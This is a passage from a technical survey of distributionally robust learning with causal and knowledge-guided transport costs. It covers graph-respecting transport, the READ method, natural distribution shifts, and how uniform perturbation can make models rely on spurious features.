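On COMPAS, the share of people whose prediction changes when only their sex and its consequences change fell from 22% to 1%. On Adult, there was little unfairness to remove, and using the causal cost lowered accuracy by six points. Roughly three quarters of the people in the full Adult dataset earn less than $50,000, so a classifier that predicted this for everyone would be about as accurate, and its predictions would not change with sex or its consequences.

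On the real datasets, the fitted equations define both the training cost and the measure of unfairness. A low unfair share therefore shows that training met its target, but does not show whether the equations are right. For Adult, the equations give age and marital status no causes and treat them as independent, although older people are more likely to have married. None of the experiments changes the distribution between training and testing.

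### Restricting the transport plan

Even with a cost on the noise, the adversary can move each person separately. For example, the adversary could raise talent for study only among people with a high talent for earning, which would make the two noise variables dependent. No causal model with independent noise produces such data. A second group of methods prevents this by restricting the transport plans, regardless of the cost function.

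Cheridito and Eckstein (2023), in *Optimal Transport and Wasserstein Distances for Causal Models*, use the causal graph to restrict transport plans. The graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In a *graph-respecting* plan, the new value of a variable may depend only on its own old value, the old and new values of its direct causes, and independent randomness. The same must hold when the plan is reversed. With arrows between all variables, this is ordinary transport. With no arrows, each variable moves on its own. The resulting distance can violate the triangle inequality, so it is not a true metric.

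Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, keep the causal model's equations fixed as well as its graph. Only the distributions of the noise variables may change, and the transport plan moves each noise variable separately. They prove that, for the same cost and radius, this ambiguity set lies inside the graph-respecting one. That set lies inside the one for *adapted* transport, which preserves only the causal order, and the adapted set lies inside the ordinary one.

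The toxin example shows how each restriction affects a spurious feature. Let the graph be $S\to Y\to V$, with infinite costs on $S$ and $Y$ and unit cost on $V$.

| Transport | What it preserves | What the new $V$ may depend on | Radius at which $V$ drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | nothing | everything | 1 |
| Adapted | causal order | $S$, $Y$, old $V$ | 1 |
| Graph-respecting | causal graph | $Y$, old $V$ | 2 |
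| Structural causal | causal equations | old noise $\eta$ | never |

The ordinary threshold of 1 came from replacing the score with $S+\eta$. The graph has no arrow from $S$ to $V$, so a plan that respects the graph cannot make this replacement. The lowest-cost alternative is to subtract $Y$, which leaves pure noise and has a transport cost of $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]=2$.

Structural causal transport can increase the noise in the score $V$ but must keep the equation $V=Y+\eta$. At $\delta=1$ the learner gives $V$ a weight of 0.2, and its error after a reversal is 1.64. The ambiguity set excludes the reversal at every radius, because the reversal changes that equation. Preserving the equations makes sense when only the population changes, but not when a clinic may rewrite its scoring rule, since the relation between $V$ and $Y$ is then unreliable.

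In a simulation with age and education, Ehyaei and colleagues compared the two smallest sets. For the squared difference between the variables, the worst-case average was 5.5% higher in the graph-respecting set than in the other at a radius of 0.1, and 29.6% higher at 0.4. For the squared sum, it was 1.1% and 1.9% higher. These percentages are rough because they come from a search over 10,000 randomly generated distributions, which the researchers used because they had no direct way to compute graph-respecting distances.

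They offer an algorithm for a relaxed version of structural causal transport, which allows every plan but penalizes dependence between the movements of different noise variables. They leave a strong duality theorem to future work, and without one there is no counterpart to the coefficient penalties above. They also do not train a predictive model.

They also prove an advantage in sampling error. Under ordinary transport in $d$ dimensions, the radius needed to cover this error shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$. Knowing the equations lets them estimate each noise distribution separately, which improves the rate to $N^{-1/2}$ for an unsquared cost. With $d = 10$ features and $N = 10{,}000$ points, these factors are about 0.40 and 0.01.

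### When the ordinary distance is small but the answer changes

Graph-respecting distance can also be used to measure whether two datasets support the same causal conclusions. Cheridito and Eckstein give an example in which half the population is wealthy. Wealthy people drink wine with probability 0.9 and are healthy with probability 0.9, and for everyone else both probabilities are 0.1. Wine has no effect on health. Suppose wealth is recorded as $\epsilon$ for the wealthy and 0 for everyone else. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to 0, so does the ordinary distance between this dataset and one with no information on wealth. But the estimated effect of wine is 0 in the first dataset for any $\epsilon > 0$, and 0.64 in the second.

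Such jumps cannot happen under the graph-respecting distance. Cheridito and Eckstein prove that the difference between two estimated effects is at most a constant times the distance, if outcomes are bounded and each person's probability of treatment stays away from 0 and 1.

*Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (Visentin and Cheridito, 2025) extends this to prediction and decision problems where the solution may use only the target's direct causes. The best achievable loss varies continuously with the graph-respecting distance if the loss is convex in the decision and does not change too abruptly with the target. Under the ordinary distance, the best achievable loss can jump. For example, let a cause be $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ with equal probability, and let the target be its sign. The cause predicts the target perfectly for every positive $\epsilon$, but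 in the limit $\epsilon=0$ it carries no information about the target, and the best squared error is 1.

The ordinary distance between the two cases is $\epsilon$. A graph-respecting plan cannot use the old cause to determine the new target, so it gets the sign wrong half the time and the distance stays at least 1. An infinite cost on $S$ and $Y$ also prevents this failure because it keeps their joint distribution fixed.

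To test the practical consequence, Visentin and Cheridito drew 10,000 points from a random linear causal model with ten variables, fitted several generative models to them, and trained predictors on the generated data using only direct causes. After interventions, the worst-case errors were clearly larger with standard generators than with one built around the causal graph. A predictor not restricted to direct causes did better than the restricted one under weak interventions. As the interventions grew stronger, its worst-case error rose quickly, but its median error barely changed.

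### What the modeler has to know

Graph-respecting transport requires only the causal graph, while structural causal transport and costs defined on the noise also require the structural equations. These equations must be invertible, so that each data point corresponds to exactly one set of noise values. Additive noise ensures this for numerical features. For a yes-or-no feature that depends on a threshold, many noise values give the same record, so the distance between two records is no longer well defined.

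All these methods also assume that no hidden variable affects two features at once. Spurious features often break this assumption, because the target can be the common cause. In the earlier example, the illness $Y$ has two effects, the clinic's score $V=Y+\eta$ and the laboratory value $W=Y+\omega$. A causal model of the features alone leaves out $Y$, so the two effects appear to be linked. If the modeler explains the link with an arrow from $V$ to $W$, regression estimates that one extra point on the score raises the laboratory value by half a point.

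The transport cost is then low for this joint movement, and the penalty applies to $\beta_V+\tfrac12\beta_W$. At a large radius, the learned weights are 5/6 on $S$, 1/3 on $W$ and −1/6 on $V$, with an error of 0.83. Protecting $S$ and $W$ directly gave an error of 0.50 in the earlier example. If a clinic adds six points to every score, the error of the model trained with the misleading cost rises to 1.83.

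Including $Y$ in the causal model solves this problem. The training labels are known, so the regression can account for $Y$, and the estimated effect of $V$ on $W$ is then zero.

### Estimated equations and wrong arrows

When the equations are estimated from data, Ehyaei and colleagues bound the learner's excess worst-case loss over the best model under the true cost. They assume that, with high probability, the estimated distance differs from the true one by at most a constant times $N^{-r}$ for some positive $r$. Under a squared cost, the bound contains the usual sampling terms plus a term proportional to $N^{-r}/\sqrt\delta$, so errors in the cost matter more when the radius $\delta$ is small, as in the guarantee for SenSR.

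If two causal models have the same graph, Cheridito and Eckstein bound the graph-respecting distance between them by a constant times the differences in their equations and noise distributions. The corresponding theorem for relaxed structural causal transport shows that the distance converges as the estimated equations approach the true ones, but gives no rate.

These results cover equations that improve with more data, but a wrong arrow can leave an error in the cost that no amount of data removes. If the hospital's modeler omits the arrow from the score to the triage index, the cost falls back to the feature-by-feature one, and the learner relies on the index again. Drawing the arrow backwards, from the index to the score, has the same effect, because a change in the scoring rule then doesn't change the index in the model. With linear equations and normal noise, regressions in the two directions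 can fit the same data equally well, so the modeler has to know which quantity the hospital computes from the other.

In graph-respecting transport, omitting an arrow from the graph is more harmful than adding a superfluous one. Cheridito and Eckstein prove that removing arrows can only increase distances and so shrink the ambiguity set. A superfluous arrow therefore makes the learner more cautious than necessary. In the toxin example, the score drops out at radius 1 instead of 2 when an arrow from $S$ to $V$ is added. A missing arrow can shrink the ambiguity set so much that it excludes the distribution that produced the data. Visentin and Cheridito state that their method takes the graph as an input, which the modeler must have estimated beforehand.

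## Costs built from earlier predictors and representations (2025–2026)

Few people who train a predictor have a causal graph they trust, but many have an earlier predictor, such as a risk score from a larger hospital. In February 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization, which builds the transport cost from such a predictor. It needs no list of suspect features and no environment labels. The cost protects whatever the earlier predictor relied on, which can include a spurious feature.

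### Shrinking toward a line instead of toward zero

Let $\theta$ be the coefficients of the earlier predictor, so that its prediction is $\theta^\top x$. The new cost has the form already met with READ, a Euclidean base cost plus a surcharge: $\|\Delta\|_2^2+\tau\,(\theta^\top\Delta)^2$. Changes that alter the earlier prediction therefore cost extra. If $\tau$ is infinite, the adversary can change the features only in combinations that leave the earlier prediction as it was. With $\theta=(2,1,0)$, for example, it can raise the first feature by 1 if it lowers the second by 2, and it can change the third at the ordinary price. By seminorm duality, the penalty is then

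$$\sqrt\delta\,\min_{\kappa}\|\beta-\kappa\theta\|_2,$$

which is $\sqrt\delta$ times the distance from $\beta$ to the line through zero and $\theta$. An isotropic penalty shrinks coefficients toward zero. This one shrinks them toward the nearest multiple of $\theta$, and the data determine which multiple that is.

The vector $\beta=(3,1,0.5)$ has length 3.20 but is only 0.67 from the line through the origin and $(2,1,0)$. The vectors $(4,2,0)$ and $(-2,-1,0)$ lie on that line, so their penalty is zero. An earlier predictor with the wrong scale or sign is therefore as useful as one that is exactly right. If the base cost uses the maximum norm and $\theta=(1,0,0)$, the penalty is $\sqrt\delta\,(|\beta_2|+|\beta_3|)$, which is a lasso penalty on every coefficient except the first.

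A finite surcharge $\tau$ expresses partial trust in $\theta$. The penalty then still includes the part of $\beta$ along $\theta$, but multiplies its square by $1/(1+\tau\|\theta\|_2^2)$. In the example, $\tau=0.6$ gives a weight of 1/4 and a penalty of $1.70\sqrt\delta$, compared with $0.67\sqrt\delta$ for an infinite surcharge and $3.20\sqrt\delta$ for none.

### Gains from small samples

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, varying how closely an earlier predictor, fitted to 800 points, resembles the target coefficients. The table shows test $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a model explains, for linear regression with 100 correlated features. Trans-Ridge is an existing transfer method that penalizes the difference from the earlier coefficients themselves rather than from their line.

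| Training points | Correlation of $\theta$ with the truth | Isotropic cost | Trans-Ridge | Infinite surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.108 | 0.391 | 0.585 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| 90 | 0.3 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.806 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.758 | 0.910 | 0.911 |

The gain in the first row is too large to come from $\theta$. A correlation of 0.3 means that $\theta$ accounts for 9% of the variance of the true coefficients. Knowing $\theta$ can therefore reduce the error from misestimated coefficients by at most 9% compared with the best ridge regression. If the knowledge-guided model reaches 0.585, a well-tuned isotropic penalty should reach about 0.54 rather than 0.108, so most of the difference reflects a weak baseline. The comparison with Trans-Ridge is more informative because it shows that using the line instead of the point helps when $\theta$ is a poor match and makes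 no difference when it is a good one.

In a classification task with 150 features, 20 training points and a correlation of 0.9, accuracy was 79.4% with the infinite surcharge, 77.8% with a competing transfer method and 56.5% with an isotropic cost. With three earlier predictors, the penalty becomes the distance from $\beta$ to the space they span. When the three contributed unequally to the truth, with 50 points and a correlation of 0.9, this penalty gave an $R^2$ of 0.850, against 0.767 for Trans-Lasso, a lasso version of the same transfer idea. When they contributed equally and the correlation was 0.7, Trans-Lasso did better, with an $R^2$ of 0.628 against 0.565.

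All these simulations draw the test points from the same distribution as the target training points. They therefore show that an earlier predictor can make up for a small sample, but they don't test performance under a shift between training and test data.

### Several directions with separate surcharges

READ, in the version of July 2026, replaces the single predictor with a *representation*: a matrix $\Theta$ whose columns $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ are directions that somebody expects to carry the predictive signal. Wang and colleagues suggest three sources for them. The columns can be leading principal components of a large unlabelled sample, coefficients fitted in other populations, or coefficients for related outcomes in the same population. The cost is

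$$\|\Delta\|_q^2+\sum_{j=1}^m\tau_j\,(\theta_j^\top\Delta)^2,$$

and the penalty is $\sqrt\delta$ times

$$\min_{\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_m}\sqrt{\Big\|\beta-\sum_j\kappa_j\theta_j\Big\|_p^2+\sum_j\frac{\kappa_j^2}{\tau_j}}.$$

The minimization splits $\beta$ into a combination of the given directions and a remainder. The remainder has full weight, and using direction $j$ adds $\kappa_j^2/\tau_j$ to the objective. This term vanishes when $\tau_j$ is infinite, and direction $j$ is excluded when $\tau_j$ is zero.

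### A radius that covers the coefficients

With an infinite surcharge, no radius makes the ambiguity set contain the distribution that generated the sample. READ therefore chooses the radius by the 2016 rule of Blanchet and colleagues, which only requires the set to contain some distribution for which the true coefficients $\beta_*$ are optimal.

For any candidate $\beta$, let $R_N(\beta)$ be the smallest transport cost of altering the data so that $\beta$ satisfies the first-order conditions of the regression. The radius is the 95% quantile of $R_N(\beta_*)$, or another quantile for a different confidence level. READ estimates the radius by drawing random values of the sampling error and solving a small quadratic program for each.

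This radius depends on how good the representation is. Take two uncorrelated features with unit variance, noise variance 1, and an infinite surcharge on $\theta=(1,0)$. The radius is about $4.6/N$ if $\beta_*=(1,1)$, but about $385/N$ if $\beta_*=(1,0.1)$, which is close to the line spanned by $\theta$. In the second case the adversary can do little to disturb the regression along $\theta$, so it needs a much larger budget to make $\beta_*$ optimal. The larger radius pulls the estimate more strongly toward the line, which is appropriate when $\theta$ is a good guide.

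The radius still shrinks as the sample grows, which limits how much it can reduce reliance on spurious features. In the toxin example, suppose the earlier predictor used only exposure $S$ and ignored the clinic's score $V$, so that $\theta=(1,0)$. With an infinite surcharge, this gives the feature-restricted cost, which removes $V$ at a radius of 1. The rule above gives a radius of about $9.3/N$, which reaches 1 only with fewer than ten patients. With 200 patients, the radius is 0.046, and the coefficient on $V$ falls only from 0.50 to 0.42. If the clinic reverses its scoring, the error is 2.92, compared with 3.50 for ERM and 1.00 for a model without $V$.

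### Tuning the surcharges

READ does not ask the user to say which directions are good. It starts from an initial estimate $\hat\beta$, finds the combination of directions closest to it, and uses the resulting weights $\hat\kappa_j$ to set

$$\tau_j=a\,\hat\kappa_j^2.$$

Cross-validation then chooses the constant $a$. For each candidate value, the method computes the matching radius, fits the model on part of the data and measures its error on the rest. It keeps the value with the lowest error and refits on the full sample. The general version also lets the exponent vary.

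READ adds little to the transport cost along directions that the current data do not support, which effectively removes them. In simulations with 50 features and 90 training points, Wang and colleagues raised the number of directions from 15 to 45, most of them of little use. READ's error stayed at 1.43, while the error of the strongest competitor, which estimates a shared low-dimensional representation, rose from 1.47 to 1.59.

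### Confidence regions and future populations

The set of all $\beta$ with $R_N(\beta)\le\delta$ is also a confidence region for $\beta_*$. In linear regression with a Euclidean base cost and a large sample, the region is an ellipsoid around the ERM estimate. Raising the surcharges makes the region narrower along the representation and wider across it. In the two-feature example with $\beta_*=(1,0.1)$, going from no surcharge to an infinite one makes the 95% region 20% narrower along $\theta$ and eight times as wide across it.

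Wang and colleagues use this shape to cover the coefficients of populations that nobody has sampled yet. They assume that the coefficients of population $e$ are

$$\beta_e=\Theta\kappa+\text{a random shift},$$

where $\Theta\kappa$ is the same everywhere. The features are uncorrelated with unit variance, and each population has its own shift. If the shifts occur only outside the representation, the probability that the region contains a future $\beta_e$ rises strictly with the surcharge. If some of the shift occurs inside, an infinite surcharge still beats an isotropic cost as long as the inside variance stays below a certain bound. The result also survives a small error in estimating the representation.

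Suppose there are two features, and their coefficients vary between populations in only one direction, with the same variance as the sampling error. A 95% region from an isotropic cost then covers the future coefficients 78% of the time, whatever that direction is. With an infinite surcharge on $\theta$, coverage is 95% if the coefficients vary perpendicular to $\theta$ and 74% if they vary along $\theta$.

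In the setting where coverage reaches 95%, the region stops narrowing across the representation however much data arrive, so it covers shifts there by leaving those coefficients almost unconstrained. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better coverage can come with more uncertainty in the directions where shifts may occur. A second theorem, for shifts that stay large as the sample grows, uses a region of fixed size. Its coverage again rises with the surcharge but need not reach 95%.

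The simulations agree with the theory. This table gives the percentage of future coefficient vectors inside nominal 95% regions, with 15 training points per feature.

| Features / directions | Inside spread as a share of outside spread | READ | Isotropic cost | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 2 | 0.05 | 94 | 70 | 74 |
| 5 / 2 | 0.30 | 75 | 49 | 53 |
| 15 / 7 | 0.05 | 92 | 63 | 74 |
| 15 / 7 | 0.30 | 53 | 31 | 40 |

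READ's coverage is highest in every row, but it falls quickly as more of the shift moves inside the representation. The simulations stop at a ratio of 0.30, so they leave out shifts that occur mainly inside the representation. For the current population, READ's 95% regions had coverage of 93% to 94% at this sample size and 94% to 95% with three times as many points.

Prediction in future populations improved too. Across twelve settings with 50 features, READ's average squared error was 1.72, compared with 2.04 for the strongest competitor and 2.32 for the isotropic cost. The lowest possible expected error was 1, the variance of the noise. These simulations place the shared part of the coefficients inside the representation by construction, so they show how much READ improves prediction when its assumption holds but don't test the assumption itself.

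### Predicting proteins from gene activity

The real data are measurements of single cells from human bone marrow, collected in 12 batches that differ in donors and laboratory conditions. The task is to predict the amounts of nine surface proteins on one type of immune cell from the activity of 400 genes. In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted coefficients in four source batches of 2,500 to 3,000 cells each and used them as the representation for new batches with only 180 training and 180 validation cells. In the second, the representation came from the other eight proteins in the same batch. The table gives test $R^2$ averaged over the nine proteins.

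| Source of the representation | Isotropic cost | Trans-Lasso | Angle-based transfer | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other batches | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Other proteins | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Angle-based transfer rewards coefficients that point in the same direction as the earlier ones. READ had the best result for only four of the nine proteins when the source was other batches, but it was best or tied for best on eight when the source was other proteins. In the second experiment, the researchers fitted the eight other proteins' coefficients on the whole target dataset, including cells later used for testing, which may inflate the results of all the transfer methods.

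Both experiments used validation cells to choose the radius, because the usual rule is impractical with 400 features. A third experiment, with 20 genes, applied the rule, and READ's confidence intervals for the shared coordinates $\kappa$ were 3% to 24% shorter than those from an isotropic cost. The batches differ from one another, but the test cells in the prediction experiments came from the same batches as the training cells, so these experiments did not test prediction in an unseen batch.

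### When the earlier predictor relied on the score

The argument for READ is that the representation is stable and that spurious variation lies outside it. Neither may hold for an earlier predictor trained by ERM. If that predictor came from a clinic with the same scoring convention, its coefficients in the toxin example are $\theta=(0.5,0.5)$. With an infinite surcharge, the adversary can raise the score only by lowering exposure by the same amount, and the penalty is $\sqrt\delta\,|a-b|/\sqrt2$. The ERM solution weights $S$ and $V$ equally, so its penalty is zero. It also has the lowest possible training error, so the learner keeps it at every radius.

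The table compares three possible earlier predictors at $\delta=1$, with unlimited data and an infinite surcharge. The third comes from a clinic that used the opposite convention.

| Earlier weights on $S$ and $V$ | Learned weights | Training error | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | −0.21, 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.41 |
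| None (isotropic cost) | 0.21, 0.35 | 0.74 | 3.25 |

With the second predictor, robust training gives no protection, and performance after the reversal is slightly worse than with an isotropic cost. The third predictor shows that letting $\kappa$ change sign can be dangerous. A positive weight on $V$ fits the current data, so the method reverses the sign of the whole predictor, which gives toxin exposure a negative weight.

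Giving $V$ a low weight in the base cost would not help with the second predictor, because every multiple of $\theta$ has zero penalty when the surcharge is infinite, whatever the other weights are. Someone would have to remove $V$ from $\theta$ itself, which restores the first row but requires knowing that $V$ is the problem.

### What cross-validation can detect

As with costs learned from labels, cross-validation on the same clinic's patients reflects only the training-error column of that table, so it selects the predictor that relies on the score. At this radius it cannot distinguish the most useful of the three predictors from the most harmful, because both give an error of 1.00. If cross-validation also chooses the radius, it will shrink the penalty for those two until the model returns to the ERM solution.

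The theory behind the tuning leads to the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues prove that, in large samples, cross-validation picks the surcharges that minimize an expression built from the covariance of the current features and $\beta_*$, the best predictor for the current population, spurious features included. The expression does not depend on how another clinic scores its patients.

The starting values can even give the causal feature the smaller surcharge. Suppose the two directions are exposure alone and the score alone, and $S$ and $\varepsilon$ have variance 10, as in the noisier version of the example. Least squares gives the score a weight of 0.91 and exposure a weight of 0.09. Because each surcharge is proportional to the squared weight, the score's surcharge is 100 times as large as exposure's.

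The 2025 paper claims that the method prevents *negative transfer*, which occurs when outside knowledge makes a model worse. For the current population, the tuning guards against directions that do not matter, predictors on the wrong scale, and predictors that fit the new data badly. It does not catch an earlier predictor that relies on a spurious relation if that relation still holds in the current data, because the predictor improves current predictions. Validation patients from a clinic with the opposite convention would expose the problem, because the tuning would then take the last column of the table into account.

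### Earlier predictors that disagree

Using predictors from both kinds of clinic as two columns of $\Theta$ does not help, even though their disagreement reveals which feature is unstable. The difference between $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0.5,-0.5)$ is $(0,1)$, the direction of the score. The predictors' span therefore contains the direction in which they disagree, and infinite surcharges protect the whole span. With only two features, the adversary then cannot move anything, and robust training reduces to ERM. With equal finite surcharges, the cost is isotropic.

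Averaging the two predictors works much better. The average, $(0.5,0)$, points along exposure alone, so the penalty falls on $V$. The weights on $V$ cancel completely only because the two conventions are exact opposites. If two of three clinics shared a convention, the average would keep a third of the original weight on $V$.

The protein experiment with other batches stacks the coefficients of four batches in this way, so any difference between those batches, including one caused by laboratory conditions, lies inside the representation. Wang and colleagues also mention combining estimates from several populations into a single stable component, which is the safer choice for guarding against spurious features.

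### Principal components and cheap directions

Principal components can include a spurious feature even though they are computed without labels. They are the directions in which the features vary most. In the toxin example, the first component is proportional to $(1,2.41)$ because the score varies more than exposure. If an infinite surcharge and a large radius force the model's weights onto this line, they are 0.25 on exposure and 0.60 on the score. The training error is then 0.54, close to ERM's, but the error after a reversal is 4.77.

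Xu, Wood and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry*, use anisotropic costs to find principal components. Principal component analysis keeps a small number of directions, chosen to minimize $E$, the average squared length of the part of the data it discards. Under an isotropic cost, the worst-case value of $E$ is $(\sqrt E+\sqrt\delta)^2$. Since $\sqrt\delta$ is the same for every choice of directions, minimizing the worst case also minimizes $E$, and the robust method returns the ordinary components at any radius.

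With a cost $\Delta^\top G\Delta$, where $G$ is a positive definite matrix, the worst case is at most

$$\Big(\sqrt E+\sqrt\delta\,\sqrt{\rho_G}\Big)^2,$$

where $\rho_G$ is the largest squared length that a change of unit cost can have in the discarded directions. They minimize this bound. As in regression, the penalty is heaviest where changes are cheap. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1.2 and 1 and transport costs of 4 and 1, and the method may keep one of them. Ordinary analysis keeps the first. The robust version switches to the second once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.036, because discarding a cheap feature exposes the reconstruction to large changes.

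A low transport cost therefore drives a feature out of the model in regression but draws it into the components in principal component analysis. The paper sets $G$ from the data, for example by lowering the cost of features that an initial analysis leaves largely unexplained. This is suitable for reconstructing shifted data. But if someone gave a suspected spurious feature a low cost in this step and then used the components as the representation in READ, they would end up protecting that feature.

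## Natural shifts and wrongly chosen costs (2022–2026)

Apart from SAL's tests on house prices and incomes, most experiments so far either built the shift into the data or had no shift. Census, health and school records instead contain natural shifts between states, patient groups or years. In tests on such records, robust methods have shown no general advantage over ordinary ones, and discarding non-causal features has usually lowered accuracy. The transport costs can also be chosen wrongly. In the toxin example, swapping them makes the learner perform worse than ERM.

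### What changes between real populations

*On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested robust learning and methods for imbalanced data on natural shifts. The July 2024 version covers five tabular datasets and 60,000 configurations. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The model class, such as boosted trees, and how it was tuned mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

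Most of the shifts changed the relation between features and target, usually written $Y|X$, but robustness research has focused on changes in the features alone. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a set of slides on this joint work, Namkoong counts 169 pairs of training and target populations where performance dropped significantly. In 80% of them, the drop came mainly from a change in $Y|X$.

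To attribute a loss in this way, Namkoong and co-workers train a classifier to tell training points from target points, then use its probabilities to weight both datasets toward the feature values they share. Any difference in loss between the weighted datasets comes from $Y|X$, and the rest comes from the features.

A low cost on $V$ covers some changes in $Y|X$, such as a clinic's reversal of its scoring. A feature-restricted cost, however, rules out any change in the relation between $S$ and $Y$. In Namkoong's example of this second kind of change, an income model trained in California has to work in Puerto Rico. The two places have different official languages, the data had no language column, and the relation changed most in occupations that require language. Adding language features improved accuracy in Puerto Rico, and no cost on the recorded features could have supplied that information.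 The 80% figure includes both kinds of change, so it doesn't show how often a well-chosen cost could have helped.

Reversals like the clinic's do happen. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. After a marketing campaign, the correlation between the number of promotional emails and leaving changed from positive to negative, and the mix of customers changed too. The researchers found both changes only once they had data from after deployment.

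### Moving only the features that shifted

The comparisons of robust methods mostly varied the type of distance and the radius, so they provide little evidence about costs for individual features. Two of Namkoong's case studies come closer to testing such costs. In the first, a model learns to predict income from people under 25 and is then applied to older people. The adversary may change only the features whose distributions differ most between age groups. The study judged its methods, which included Wasserstein robust learning, by their accuracy in the worst age group. The second case study applies a model of public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana, where the relation between income and coverage had changed most.

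In both cases, performance varied a lot with the features selected, but neither case yields a dependable rule for selecting them. Ranking features by how far they moved can also give a stable feature a low transport cost, as happened with the winter and summer measurements of toxin exposure.

Namkoong also found that the worst case a robust method optimizes for did not match the real targets. Tree models trained on the worst-case distribution from a Kullback–Leibler set did better in the worst of 50 states, but their overall accuracy dropped a lot.

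### The price of keeping only the causes

With a large radius, a feature-restricted cost amounts to ordinary training on the protected features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this kind of restriction without using transport. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with natural domains such as states or patient groups. For each task, they used existing research to sort the features. *Causal* features almost certainly influence the target, and the target does not plausibly influence them. *Arguably causal* features include the causal features and others that might be causes. *Anti-causal* features are effects of the target.

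In the diabetes task, for example, education, former smoking, sex and marital status counted as causal. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure was anti-causal. Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, tuned them on the training domain and tested them in a new domain.

Models trained on all features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the training and the new domains in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less between domains than the causal models' accuracy did. The causal models did little more than predict the most common label in seven tasks. Invariant risk minimization and similar methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

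The anti-causal features are the closest match to the clinic's score. Used alone, they predicted no better than a constant in the training domain, and in two of five tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. A transport cost that removed them would have lowered accuracy under these shifts.

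Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the result. They removed or added one feature at a time and drew 500 random subsets per task. The conclusion held except for a few subsets in one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill the question tests improved accuracy in the new domain, although it is plainly a cause.

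Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the causal features were not stable. They examined three tasks with large gaps between the two kinds of model. In the income task, place of birth and race counted as causal, but their relation to income changed a lot between domains, while many non-causal features hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues attribute this to wrong causal labels or unrecorded common causes. A transport cost built from that causal list would have put a high cost on changing place of birth and a low cost on changing stable features.

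They also simulate a target $y=ax+s\,b^\top r+\text{noise}$, with $x$ as the causal feature and $r$ as the others. As in the toxin example, the model that uses only $x$ performs better if $s$ changes from 1 in training to −1 in testing, and the model that uses all features performs better if $s$ stays at 1. But the equation as written also makes $r$ a cause of $y$, so the simulation compares stable features with unstable ones, not causes with non-causes.

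The two sides disagree less than it seems. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold in ordinary tabular data. They suggest that causal methods may help in predicting hospital mortality across a change of clinical information system. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons ERM often beats invariant predictors on realistic benchmarks. The available training domains usually aren't enough to identify which features are invariant, and even the invariant features may predict poorly in a particular target population.

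### How uniform perturbation can favor a spurious feature

An isotropic cost avoids having to decide which features are spurious, but it isn't neutral. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that it can make a model use a spurious feature that ERM would ignore. They study adversarial training, in which the adversary may move every data point by up to a fixed distance $r$. For linear regression on normally distributed data, they prove that the worst-case squared error is

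$$\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;r\,\|\beta\|_*\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}+r^2\|\beta\|_*^2.$$

With $r=\sqrt\delta$, this is the Wasserstein formula except for the factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ in the middle term. They differ because a shared budget lets the adversary move points with large residuals farther.

The theorem assumes that the spurious features add nothing once the core features are known, so ERM with unlimited data gives them no weight. Robust training does give them weight, and a variant of the toxin example shows why. Suppose the clinic bases its score on exposure instead of illness, so that $Y=S+\varepsilon$ and $V=S+\eta$. ERM gives $S$ a weight of 1 and $V$ a weight of 0. But splitting a weight of 1 into two halves reduces its Euclidean length from 1 to 0.71, so the split lowers the penalty. With an isotropic cost and $\delta=0.25$, the robust weights are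 0.32 on $S$ and 0.19 on $V$. If the clinic then reverses the score to $V=-S+\eta$, this model's error rises from 1.27 to 1.80. A robust model that can use only $S$ has an error of 1.33 in both cases. With an infinite cost on $S$, the learner keeps the ERM weights at every radius, and the error stays at 1.

A maximum-norm cost penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, so splitting a weight between features does not reduce the penalty. But if the clinic multiplies its scores by three, the model starts to use them. In their five-feature simulations, Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that the maximum norm led to spurious reliance only when the spurious features had the larger scale. Euclidean perturbations increased this reliance without any rescaling.

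They then examined 20 image classifiers trained adversarially on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, covering every combination of two network sizes, two norms and five perturbation limits. One test replaces each image's background with one from the same class or from a random class, and measures how much lower accuracy is with the random-class backgrounds. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten Euclidean models and five of the ten maximum-norm models. One Euclidean model lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network. After they retrained only the last layer on Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between common and rare combinations of bird and background was larger than for ordinary networks in all ten Euclidean models and six of the maximum-norm models.

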